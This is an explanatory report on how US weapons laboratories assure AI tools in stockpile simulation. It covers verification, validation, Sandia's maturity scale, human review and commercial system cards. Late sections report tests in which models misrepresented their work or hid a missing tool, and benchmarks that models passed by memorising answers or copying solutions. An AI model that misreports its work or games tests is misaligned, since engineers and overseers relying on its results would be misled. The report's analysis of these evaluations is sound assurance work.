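# Assurance of AI tools in nuclear stockpile simulation and similar national security work

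## How US weapons laboratories use simulation and AI

Stockpile stewardship is the programme through which the United States keeps its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without explosive nuclear tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, runs it. Three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do its science and much of its engineering. They work mainly by computer simulation, which they check against experiments and the records of old tests. In recent years they have added artificial intelligence (AI) programs that imitate slow simulations, inspect parts, draft code or propose designs. Someone must approve such a tool before engineers rely on it. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a tool for a stated use.

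### From nuclear tests to simulation

The United States conducted 1,054 explosive nuclear tests during the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). A designer who doubted a calculation could ask for a test. In 1992 the government began a moratorium on testing. It shifted the laboratories from developing new warheads to refurbishing existing ones, and funded them to develop ways to assess warheads without exploding them. Congress and successive administrations have at times argued over whether this approach is enough to sustain confidence in the weapons.

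Thuc Hoang, then director of NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program (ASC), explained in *Applying HPC and AI/ML Capabilities for Stockpile Stewardship Mission* (2021) that confidence in the stockpile once came from nuclear tests and now has to come from simulations, which the laboratories validate against historic test data and focused experiments. Those experiments include subcritical ones in Nevada, in which explosives drive plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 of these between 1992 and August 2025. Hoang's chart of the transition also shows designers who had worked on live tests giving way to a second and third generation who have not.

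Los Alamos and Livermore, the physics laboratories, between them designed the nuclear part of every US warhead. Sandia designs the non-nuclear components, such as power sources and radiation-hardened electronics, and fits the warhead to the missile or aircraft that carries it. ASC supplies all three with supercomputers, simulation codes and the specialists who maintain them. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), NNSA's administrator asked Congress for $910 million for ASC for fiscal year 2027. In 2021 Hoang put the three laboratories' codes at 50.4 million lines in total, and a typical code that couples several kinds of physics at 1.3 million. Building one such code took a large team 15 years or more and cost over $1 billion. A single large problem can occupy a supercomputer for months.

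Four sorts of decision rest on these codes:

- **Design.** Engineers compare options for a refurbished or new warhead before anyone makes hardware.
- **Qualification.** They show that a part will survive the heat, vibration and radiation it is meant to meet.
- **Surveillance.** Inspectors examine weapons as they age, and when they find something odd, analysts simulate whether it does any harm.
- **The yearly judgement of the stockpile.** Under the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, each laboratory head must report on the weapons in that laboratory's charge, including whether any problem needs a nuclear test to resolve it.

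Hoang told the same audience that the country needs high-fidelity simulation "to either establish or negate the need for return to underground testing". A bad simulation could therefore miss a real fault or show one that does not exist.

### Three checks, on a shelf bracket

Engineers have three separate ways of asking whether to believe a simulation, and the words for them are easy to mix up. Take a flat steel bar 30 cm long, 3 cm wide and 1 cm thick, fixed to a wall at one end, with a load of 200 newtons (about 20 kg) hanging from the other. A textbook formula gives the droop of the tip:

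δ = F L³ / (3 E I), with I = w t³ / 12

Here F is the load, L the length, w the width, t the thickness and E the stiffness of steel, about 200 gigapascals. The answer is 3.6 mm.

Verification checks that a program correctly solves its equations or does its stated computation. The engineer runs the program on this bar and checks its result against the exact answer, 3.6 mm. She then has the program divide the bar into smaller and smaller pieces and checks that the remaining error shrinks at the rate expected from theory.

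Validation checks a model against independent real-world data to determine whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. Suppose an engineer hangs a weight on a real shelf bracket and the gauge reads 4.4 mm, which is 0.8 mm more than the program predicted. The program solved its equations correctly, but they assume a rigid wall and the screws give a little. The error would not matter if the shelf held books, but it might if the shelf held an optical instrument.

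Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction may be, and from which causes. Suppose she knows the load to within 5%, the length to 1%, and the thickness and stiffness to 2% each. The formula cubes length and thickness, so their errors contribute about 3% and 6%. If the four errors are independent, they combine as √(5² + 3² + 6² + 2²), which is about 8.6%, or 0.3 mm. Thickness contributes most, so she should measure it more precisely. The 0.8 mm gap between program and gauge is well over 0.3 mm, so it probably comes from something the model leaves out.

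None of this supports a prediction for 2,000 newtons. The formula gives 36 mm, but ordinary structural steel would have bent permanently well before that load. Predicting beyond the conditions the data cover is called extrapolation. A weapons laboratory cannot avoid it because it has archived records of full-scale tests but, under the moratorium, gets no new ones. All three checks also take computer time, and Hoang estimated that doing them properly multiplies the demand for computing by about a thousand.

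### What the AI tools do, and who would notice a mistake

That thousandfold increase in computing explains much of the interest in surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow physics simulations. Engineers run the slow code at many chosen settings, train a model on the pairs of settings and results, and then query the model instead of the code. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), the plan that ASC drew up with the three laboratories, puts the gain at up to three orders of magnitude, with "only limited degradation in accuracy". The plan does not tie this figure to a particular simulation or quantify the loss of accuracy, and it makes the case for a research budget, so the figure is safer to read as a best case than as a typical one.

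A surrogate learns the full code's errors and adds its own, which are usually worst at settings far from its training runs. When a designer uses it to shortlist options and reruns the shortlist on the full code, the rerun exposes any option that the surrogate overrated. But nobody reruns the options it wrongly rejected, so a good design lost that way goes unnoticed. The risk is greater in uncertainty studies, where the surrogate replaces thousands of full runs that nobody will perform, and a small bias could go straight into the reported uncertainty.

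Other learned models sit inside a physics code and replace one step of it. Hoang's example comes from Livermore's simulations of inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers squeeze a tiny capsule of fuel. The code must calculate how strongly hot material near a gold wall absorbs radiation (its opacity), which can take 90% of the running time. A neural network did this step ten times faster. If the other 10% of the work is unchanged, the whole run gets about five times faster, and no improvement to the network could make it more than ten times faster. An error in such a component spreads, because the code uses each opacity to compute the next temperature, which sets the next opacity. The run may still finish normally and produce plausible results. A developer who can switch the original calculation back on and compare the two is well placed to catch the fault, unlike an analyst who sees only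 the final result.

Using AI to inspect parts is closer to what industry already does. Ahrens and colleagues proposed using it to screen materials and parts for defects in real time, much as AI assists with medical imaging. Their example is a Los Alamos method that classifies each pixel of thermal-camera footage showing the molten spatter thrown off as a laser builds a metal part from powder. A missed flaw is worse than a false alarm, which only leads to a second look at a sound part. The flawed part goes on to assembly, and unless another test catches it, the next chance to find the flaw may be a surveillance inspection years later. Ahrens and colleagues note that the weapons complex often needs only a handful of a given part, and that the failure of one can be catastrophic. Small batches also yield few flawed examples for training the tool or measuring how often it misses defects.

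Language models work on documents and code. The 2023 plan included a "knowledge assistant" for weapons designers, which the laboratories would make by further training a general model on classified records, partly to help new staff learn about earlier work. But new staff would probably miss a false statement about an old design that a veteran might spot. Another hoped-for use of such models was finding the root cause of defects. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, which does civil reactor work, already draft safety documents with AI. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), the computational scientist Jackson Harter estimates that AI gets the job 70 to 90% done and says that the expert must examine the result and remains responsible for it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sandia Names Rob Leland Chief AI Officer*, Sandia plans to offer automated coding tools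 to its wider workforce early in 2027, after a pilot. Coding errors that don't cause a crash will go unnoticed unless a test happens to cover the faulty line or a reviewer understands the physics behind it.

Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by running tools and programs themselves, are the newest of these tools. Sandia has one that simplifies the geometry of a part before simulation. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) reported that when an analyst types an instruction to remove every hole and rounded corner below a certain radius, the agent does in under a second what used to take hours or days. In the bracket example, if a crack would start at one of the small holes, deleting that hole would make the simulation run more smoothly and the part look stronger. Nothing in the output would prompt a second look, and the analyst would notice the missing hole only by going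 back to the original drawing.

The most ambitious published case is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. NNSA's administrator described the design process in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. Engineers gave a commercial AI model the specifications, and it generated thousands of options, which were narrowed using simulations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer. Engineers then refined the remaining designs with the model, and people made the final choice. In May 2026 the laboratories dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah, and NNSA (2026) called both flights successful. The agency also described the product as 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing", but its announcement gives no cost figures to support the comparison.

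The flights are stronger evidence than any simulation result, but they are evidence about a vehicle that engineers can drop and measure, so testing can reveal a bad airframe. Engineers have no comparable test of a warhead's nuclear performance, so the success carries over to non-nuclear parts much better than to the physics package.

### The 2023 strategy and what has changed since

Ahrens and colleagues had four aims: to apply AI to weapons work with the people who design and build the weapons, to develop methods suited to that work, to connect data scattered across the sites, and to train and keep staff. Their examples are now more dated than their account of how AI for weapons work differs from AI in industry.

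A model may need tens of thousands to millions of training samples, but the laboratories have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of old nuclear tests, so much of the remaining data has to come from simulation. The laboratories also face tighter accuracy limits than industry or universities usually do. Because errors have more serious consequences, the paper recommended confining AI to validated solutions or keeping a person in the loop until methods for trusting it matured. It also said that much of industry checks its models less rigorously, which is fair for consumer software but less so for aircraft.

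In the same year, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that AI would probably complement physics simulation rather than replace it, and that deterrence was too important to rest on unproven technology alone. Aires Tide fits the forecast about simulation, since the physics codes did the screening.

The laboratories' use of simulation and AI has grown considerably. Livermore's designers began running El Capitan on classified work in the spring of 2025, in time for that year's assessment of the stockpile. Sandia cut the time to build a system-level model for a new warhead, the W93, from six months to six weeks. NNSA credits AI tools among other things, but new graphics processors also sped up the simulations, and the two effects are not separated in the published account. In October 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that a Mr Beck,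 a nominee to a senior NNSA post, had said in written answers that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead. He did not specify which decisions the AI informed.

A month later President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and apply AI to them. By then Congress was writing its own limits, and the 2026 defence act added a provision to the U.S. Code that restricts NNSA's AI money to its nuclear security missions. In July 2026 NNSA announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). Williams told Congress in April 2026 that NNSA would no longer define itself solely as a scientific stewardship organization and would concentrate on producing weapons, including novel ones on short timelines. The more a new design differs from anything tested before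 1992, the less useful the archive is for assessing it and the more any surrogate must extrapolate.

The largest change since 2023 is where the models come from. The strategy was to borrow outside technology and adapt it. Aires Tide used a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available, which a company had built for the open market. The laboratories ran it on classified machines such as Venado at Los Alamos. In the comparisons that follow, commercial deployment means selling an AI product to many customers for general use. The maker cannot know every question that buyers will ask, so it tests the product broadly. A weapons laboratory usually knows its question exactly and has to show that the tool is good enough to answer it.

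## Deciding how much evidence a use requires

Before anyone tests a model, someone has to write down its context of use, which is the specific question the model will help answer and how much the decision depends on that answer. Otherwise testers don't know what to check, because a model can predict one quantity well and another badly. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes this the first of its 16 recommendations for learned models of physical systems. Its running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. A researcher who studies how the ice moves needs its thickness and speed everywhere. A planner worried about sea level needs only the mass of ice lost, but that figure has to be reliable under every emissions scenario.

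They also want the modeller to state separately the conditions under which she checks the program, tunes the model, validates it and uses it. For the glacier, she checks the program on idealized ice sheets, tunes the model to the measured surface speed of a steady glacier, validates it on a decade of observed change, and uses it to forecast the year 2100. Each step has fewer data than the one before, and the last has none. Comparing the four sets of conditions shows how far the model must extrapolate, and she can do this before she has a result to defend.

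How much evidence a use requires then depends on the consequence of the application and the degree to which the model is the only source of information for the decision (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024, *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*). A practical way to judge this dependence is to list what else would catch a wrong answer before it did harm. If the list is empty, the decision rests on the model, however the project's paperwork describes it.

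The statement also needs an accuracy target. Jakeman and colleagues concede that "acceptable" is subjective and that the people who will rely on the model have to define it. They suggest that someone forecasting sea level might ask for a precision of 1% of the mean, while an aerospace designer may need much higher precision. It is wise to set the target before first comparing the model with data, because a team that sets it afterwards will be tempted to put it just above the error it found.

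### Sandia's six elements and four levels

The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) is Sandia's scale for grading the evidence behind a simulation. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) proposed it in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, partly to counter colleagues' claims that the simulation with the most detailed physics must predict best, and that a certain scientist was so good that any simulation he or she produced was trustworthy. They pointed to the large risk studies of nuclear reactors and buried waste, where detailed physics had turned out to be one of several ingredients.

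Assessors grade a simulation on six elements. The first two are how faithfully the model represents the object's shape and surroundings, and how sound its physics and material models are, including how much tuning they needed. The next two are code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program and its algorithms, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in the particular run. The fifth is validation, and the sixth is uncertainty quantification together with sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs that most affect the results.

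Each element gets a level from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0** rests on personal judgement and suits a scoping study.
- **Level 1** has some informal assessment behind it, reviewed inside the organization, and suits early design support.
- **Level 2** has some formal assessment and suits work that supports the qualification of a part alongside other evidence.
- **Level 3** has formal assessment of essentially everything, reviewed by independent outsiders. It is for qualification or certification that rests mainly on simulation, where full-system tests do not carry the case.

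The 2007 report's summary specifies an external group to review work at level 2, but its detailed text specifies an internal one. A laboratory that adopts the scale should settle this in writing, since outside reviewers of classified work need clearances and time.

Uncertainty analysis best shows how quickly the requirements rise from level to level. At level 0 an analyst runs a single calculation and perhaps a few what-if cases. At level 1 she carries uncertain inputs through the model, but she may assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. The shelf bracket calculation, which combined four independent errors into a single figure of 8.6%, would meet level 1.

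At level 3 the analyst must keep two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout. Aleatory uncertainty is real variation, such as differences in weld strength from part to part. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of something that has a definite value, such as the friction of a surface nobody has measured. A manager deciding where to spend money needs to know which kind she faces, because measuring the surface would remove the ignorance but measuring the welds would not make them identical. The analyst must also study the uncertainty that extrapolation adds, vary the form of the model as well as its inputs, and show that the numerical error in the uncertainty calculation is small. She may make no significant assumptions, and independent reviewers must examine the work.

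An analyst would have a hard time defending a level 3 score for a purely learned model used outside the range of its training data. Jakeman and colleagues point out that learned models add two errors of their own, one from training on a finite sample and one from an optimizer that may settle on a mediocre solution. They also judge that reliable ways of estimating the error in a purely learned model's structure still need significant research.

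Oberkampf and colleagues have the team score the evidence first, considering the project's needs as little as possible, and only then write the required level beside each score. An assessor who knows the required level while scoring is more likely to find that the work meets it. In Oberkampf and colleagues' illustration, the six scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, against requirements of 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The physics and the code verification meet their requirements, and the uncertainty work falls three levels short.

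A higher score doesn't mean a more accurate prediction. If a team raises its uncertainty score from 0 to 1 by studying weld strength, the prediction doesn't change, but the manager now knows that the welds matter. Validation and uncertainty can score no more than two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, because agreement with an experiment proves little if numerical errors may have helped to produce it. Nobody should average the six scores. The 2007 report compares averaging them to working out the strength of a chain from the average strength of its links. If managers insist on a summary, it should give the lowest, mean and highest scores together.

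### What changes for a model that learns from data

Sandia built the scale for programs that solve physical equations. A network fitted only to measurements is fully empirical, so it scores level 0 for physics however well it predicts, and it has no governing equations to verify. By 2022 Sandia had a project to adapt the scale. Oldfield (2022), in *AI for Security*, described a plan to combine PCMM with the existing proposal *Datasheets for Datasets* and try the result on a classifier that judges the health of ageing devices from signals recorded in non-destructive tests. According to Sandia's *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning*, those data are scarce, and the project focuses on that problem.

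Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* lists six elements in the adapted set, which correspond roughly to the six old ones as follows.

| Element in 2007 | Element for a learned model | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Data representation | Do the data represent the cases the model will meet? |
| Physics and material models | Domain awareness | Which physical behaviour must the model preserve, and does it? |
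| Code verification | Code correctness | Can the team vouch for the software? |
| Solution verification | Solution explainability | Can the model's users follow why it gave this answer? |
| Validation | Validation | Do predictions match true data kept out of training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can the team reduce, and which not? |

Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, considers validation and uncertainty the two areas that transfer readily to AI, though assessing uncertainty takes more work. Her example is an epidemic model whose equations leave something out, so the modeller adds a neural network to supply the missing part. The network can reduce the original error, but its weights, architecture and training each add uncertainty that the equations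 alone did not have.

Verification, the checking of code and solutions, is harder to carry over, and Acquesta calls it one of the hardest elements to define. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but this does not guarantee that training has found a good one.

Explainability is the newest element, and its place is the most doubtful. Goode and colleagues drafted levels for it. At level 0 the team explains nothing. At level 3 it explains both individual predictions and the model's overall behaviour, checks those explanations thoroughly, argues rigorously why a simpler, interpretable model would not do, and brings in reviewers from outside the institution. They warned that an explanation is itself an approximation of the model, that people seldom check explanations, and that the field has no agreed standards for them. The follow-up poster,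 *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (2025), still treats interpretability as a requirement in high-consequence work.

Jakeman, also at Sandia, and colleagues keep both kinds of verification and put explanation last of their 16 recommendations. That order is better for a surrogate, because the team can measure its error directly by comparing it with the slow code at any setting they are willing to spend computing time on. An explanation might usefully reveal that the surrogate relies on an irrelevant input, but it won't measure how many megapascals the answer is off by.

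### One surrogate, two uses

Suppose an engineering team designs a ribbed steel bracket to hold an instrument above a walkway. The highest stress in the bracket must stay below 150 megapascals. A full simulation of one shape takes six hours, so the team simulates 400 shapes and trains a surrogate on the results. On shapes kept out of training, the surrogate is usually within 3% of the full simulation.

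The team first uses the tool to rank 5,000 candidate shapes. It reruns the best 30 on the full code, then builds three and loads them until they bend. A 3% error barely changes the ranking, and the reruns and load tests would expose a bad shape that ranked highly, so at worst the team misses a good design.

Months later a supplier delivers a batch of brackets with the ribs machined slightly too thin. Someone enters the measured thickness into the same surrogate, gets 146 megapascals, and proposes accepting the batch. If a bracket breaks, the instrument falls on someone. A 3% error is now more than 4 megapascals, enough to put the true stress over the limit, and any error in the full code adds to that. None of the 400 training shapes had ribs that thin.

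The table grades the surrogate on the adapted elements. The levels are illustrative and follow the wording of the 2007 scale.

| | Evidence the team has | Needed for screening | Needed for acceptance, with a load test on the batch | Needed for acceptance on the surrogate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | | low | high | high |
| Dependence on the model | | some | high | total |
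| Data representation | 1 (400 simulated shapes, no thin ribs) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Domain awareness | 1 (stress rises with load, checked informally) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Code correctness | 2 (software tested and reviewed in-house) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Solution explainability | 0 (none attempted) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Validation | 1 (load tests on an older bracket) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 1 (one overall error figure) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

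The surrogate is good enough for screening. For acceptance, it falls short on five of the six elements if the team also load-tests the batch, and on all six if it doesn't. Because the same model is adequate for one use and not the other, a blanket approval of the bracket surrogate would be a mistake. The required levels within a column can also differ. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) had to explain this to Sandia's teams in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*. They also corrected an unwritten rule that any analysis for the weapons program must reach level 2, since simulations with lower scores often give decision-makers useful information.

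Raising five or six scores could take months. Running the full code once on the thin-ribbed shape takes six hours, and the decision would then not need the surrogate. The surrogate saves time over thousands of queries, but this decision needs only one. The case for raising the scores would be stronger if the factory wanted to judge each bracket individually, using that bracket's measurements.

### The interim rule on human review

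In their 2023 strategy, Ahrens and colleagues proposed that, for high-consequence decisions, AI be limited to "validated solutions" or used with a person in the loop. They meant the rule to be temporary, until researchers had combined the established checks on simulations with newer work on bias, interpretability and explainability. The strategy gives no date for lifting the rule and no test for deciding when these questions are settled.

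Because of the "or", a person in the loop is enough on paper even for a model nobody has validated. In the bracket case, an inspector could see that the surrogate's answer of 146 is below 150 and sign. She would be a human in the loop, but the decision would depend on the surrogate as much as before, because she had nothing to compare its answer with. If she also had results from a load test or a run of the full code, she could catch the error. Human review should lower the grade only when the reviewer has evidence of her own, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. Reviewers at Sandia may not have enough time, since Acquesta lists decisions under time pressure among the conditions that set its work apart.

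"Validated solutions" is no clearer. It could mean answers that someone has checked one by one, or answers from a model that is used only within the stated range over which it was validated. Either way, "validated" implies comparison with experiments. NNSA's simulation program adopted its definition of validation from two engineering societies, and Oberkampf and colleagues note that those societies accept only measured data as the standard of comparison. On that reading, a surrogate compared only with the code it imitates is not validated, and its answers need human review.

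### Can a team simply award itself the scores?

Hills and colleagues reviewed Sandia's experience after several versions of PCMM and found that practice ranged from one analyst quickly filling in the table to teams meeting repeatedly until they agreed. Some cells were worded so vaguely that even specialists interpreted them differently. Results rarely reached the customer or changed a program. The review also recorded the attitude that the exercise was "a waste of my time, my customer trusts me", which is close to the faith in individual scientists that the 2007 report was meant to replace.

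The original designers anticipated part of this problem. They told assessors to record the actual state of the work, not a status that would "look good" in a program review, but gave them no way to enforce this. The scale's wording also makes the problem more likely. Words such as "some", "most" and "significant" separate one level from the next, so two honest engineers could score the bracket surrogate a level apart.

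Sandia responded by changing the procedure more than the table. An assessment team would include at least one analyst, one developer of the code, one experimentalist, one customer and one PCMM specialist, and Sandia trained a pool of these specialists. Before scoring, the team needed an understanding of what the customer wanted, a ranked list of the physical effects that matter, and some sign that the simulation could reproduce reality at all. Where members still disagreed, the chart would show the low, middle and high scores. Sandia removed the word "maturity" from the column headings because it sounded like a school grade. Four weapons-related projects tried out an intermediate version.

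Swiler and Knupp state the principle behind these changes in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, where they write that the scale is a communication tool and must come with a discussion of the supporting evidence. On that view, a "2" for validation is worthless without evidence, while a "1" with the test reports attached may be quite useful. The evidence has to be read to answer the objection that scores are opinions, and the 2013 review found that few customers had read it. It is hard to judge from outside whether practice has improved since, because most assessments concern weapons components and stay inside the laboratories. The machine-learning version is weaker on this point than the original because there is no agreed standard for scoring explainability.

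### The same grading elsewhere

NASA developed a similar scheme to tell the people who approve launches how far they could trust results from models and simulations. It issued an interim standard in 2006 and made it permanent in 2008. One of the two scales it proposed had seven elements and four levels, running from research to rigorous. That scale overlapped with Sandia's but also graded the qualifications of the person running the model. Sandia's 2013 team drafted a similar element, which is useful when outside contractors do the analysis, but left it out. Oberkampf and colleagues thought NASA's great advance was to score a model's credibility separately from how much credibility a use requires, and they built PCMM the same way.

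The Defense Department relies less on grades and more on accreditation, in which an official certifies that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The department calls a model validated only if it is accurate enough for its intended use. It is less strict about what the model is compared with, and accepts another computer code or expert opinion. A contractor could therefore reasonably call the bracket surrogate validated after comparing it with the full simulation, and an engineer at Sandia could reasonably disagree. Anyone moving a tool from one setting to the other should ask what it was compared with.

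In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance proposing a seven-step scheme for companies that use AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company states its question and its context of use, rates the risk, plans the evidence, gathers it, documents it and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk rating depends on the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, the same two factors that Sandia uses. In one of the agency's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model identifies the patients who can safely go home without overnight monitoring. If nothing else informs that choice, influence and consequence are both rated high.

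The consequences of an error are a better guide to how much evidence a use needs than whether the user is a government or a business. People often claim that government has to meet a standard for AI in weapons work that commerce does not, and Ahrens and colleagues came close to this when they predicted that NNSA's demands for trustworthy AI would exceed most, if not all, of those outside. But neither Sandia's levels nor the FDA's risk rating depends on ownership. The drug company is a commercial firm, and regulators require reactor operators, many of them private, to keep their safety calculations traceable and reproducible, while a scoping study at a weapons laboratory belongs only at level 0.

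Grading by consequence requires knowing what question the model will be used to answer. The maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, so the buyer, whether a bank or Los Alamos, has to do the grading. Grading by consequence also doesn't account for whether the required evidence can be obtained. For the bracket, a laboratory and a private manufacturer would need the same evidence and could run the same load tests. Level 3 validation assumes an extensive set of experiments on hardware very like the real thing, which an aircraft maker can carry out by loading a wing until it breaks. The nuclear performance of a new warhead requires an equally high level of validation, but the moratorium rules out the equivalent test.

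## What evidence a commercial model arrives with

A laboratory can test an AI model it buys, even though the moratorium rules out a full test of a warhead. It will first want to know how much testing the vendor has already done. The buyer of a frontier model usually gets a system card, in which the developer reports tests of the model at release, along with benchmark scores, findings by outside evaluators and security certificates. The buyer also knows that many other customers use the product. Each of these supports a claim, but some of the claims are weaker or no longer hold when the model is used for physics on a closed network.

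| What arrives | Claim it supports | For a physics task inside a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer looked for misuse, deception and unsafe behaviour and published results | Useful on how the model behaves, weak on whether a calculated number is right |
| Benchmark scores | The model solved a certain share of a fixed set of tasks | Holds as far as the tasks resemble the laboratory's |
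| Outside evaluators' findings | Someone other than the maker tested for certain dangers | Holds for those dangers and for the version tested |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant examined the vendor's security controls | Holds for the vendor's own service, which a closed network does not use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has an organized way of managing AI risks | Holds, but concerns the company and not the model's answers |
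| FedRAMP authorization | A cloud service meets federal security rules for unclassified data | Holds for unclassified work in that cloud only |
| Record of use | Customers have run into the common faults, and the vendor has had the chance to fix them | Holds for faults that ordinary users notice |

This bundle of evidence is useful to a company that wants help with letters, customer questions or routine code, because the vendor tested the model on much the same work and staff can usually spot a bad answer. The engineer with the ribbed bracket will find very little in it that helps her determine the highest stress in the bracket or how far off that figure may be.

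### Reading one system card as a reviewer

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis does not specify which versions, but an OpenAI system card is a fair example to work through. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with its flagship model.

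A reviewer might start with physical units, since a mistake there can be large and still look plausible. The shelf bracket carried 200 newtons, or about 45 pounds. If a model reads "45" off an American drawing and treats it as newtons, the formula gives a droop of 0.8 mm, which looks reasonable for a shelf, instead of 3.6 mm. The first nine sections of OpenAI's card cover topics such as unsafe requests, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), health, false statements and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. None of them has a heading for units, arithmetic or physics.

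The closest evidence on numerical accuracy is a test of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that it picked these conversations because they provoke errors, so the rates don't show how often Astra errs in ordinary use. The test also counts errors without measuring their size, while the decision about the bracket depends on whether 146 megapascals might really be 151. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, and few would notice a stress that is 3% out.

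Those sections include no test on the laboratory's own kind of problem, but the coding tests are worth reading closely. OpenAI set tasks designed to elicit misreporting, such as claiming a check that was never run. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI removed a search tool that the task needed, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. The laboratory can't use either ratio as an error rate for its own work, but it can easily copy the tests. An engineer could disconnect the stress program from an agent, ask for the stress in the bracket, and see whether the agent reports the problem or makes up a number.

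The card also contains little information on stability between versions. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models "may reflect later versions of those models", so a product can change after release and keep its name. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next generation, 75 days after the Astra card. Newer versions can also be worse in some areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Performance on calculations could change just as unevenly.

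The change log also deserves a reviewer's attention. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original run. Neither the log nor the corrected table gives the old scores. To its credit, OpenAI published the correction, but anyone who approved the model for medical use based on the first table relied on wrong numbers.

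On Sandia's adapted scale, a team with only this card would struggle to justify more than a 0 for data representation or validation on the bracket question. OpenAI describes the training data in a few sentences, and the reviewer can't tell from them which engineering problems the data included. Two coding benchmarks showed in 2026 that this gap matters more than it may appear to.

### Two benchmarks that failed an audit

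A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, from 2023, draws on bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code and writes a fix, which is checked with tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard part of model launches.

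The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the results. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested features.

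The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Auditing problems that a model keeps failing can expose tests that reject good fixes, but it rarely exposes tests that accept bad ones, which are the greater risk for a laboratory.

The same review found that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the official fix or word-for-word details of the problem for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one task when given only its ID number. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it.

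OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Later that year it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software had screened the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. This time the audit did find tests that were too lax. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the researchers and their agents.

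The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, some models must have passed broken tasks to score above roughly 70%, either because the tests were lax or because the models somehow knew what the instructions left out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

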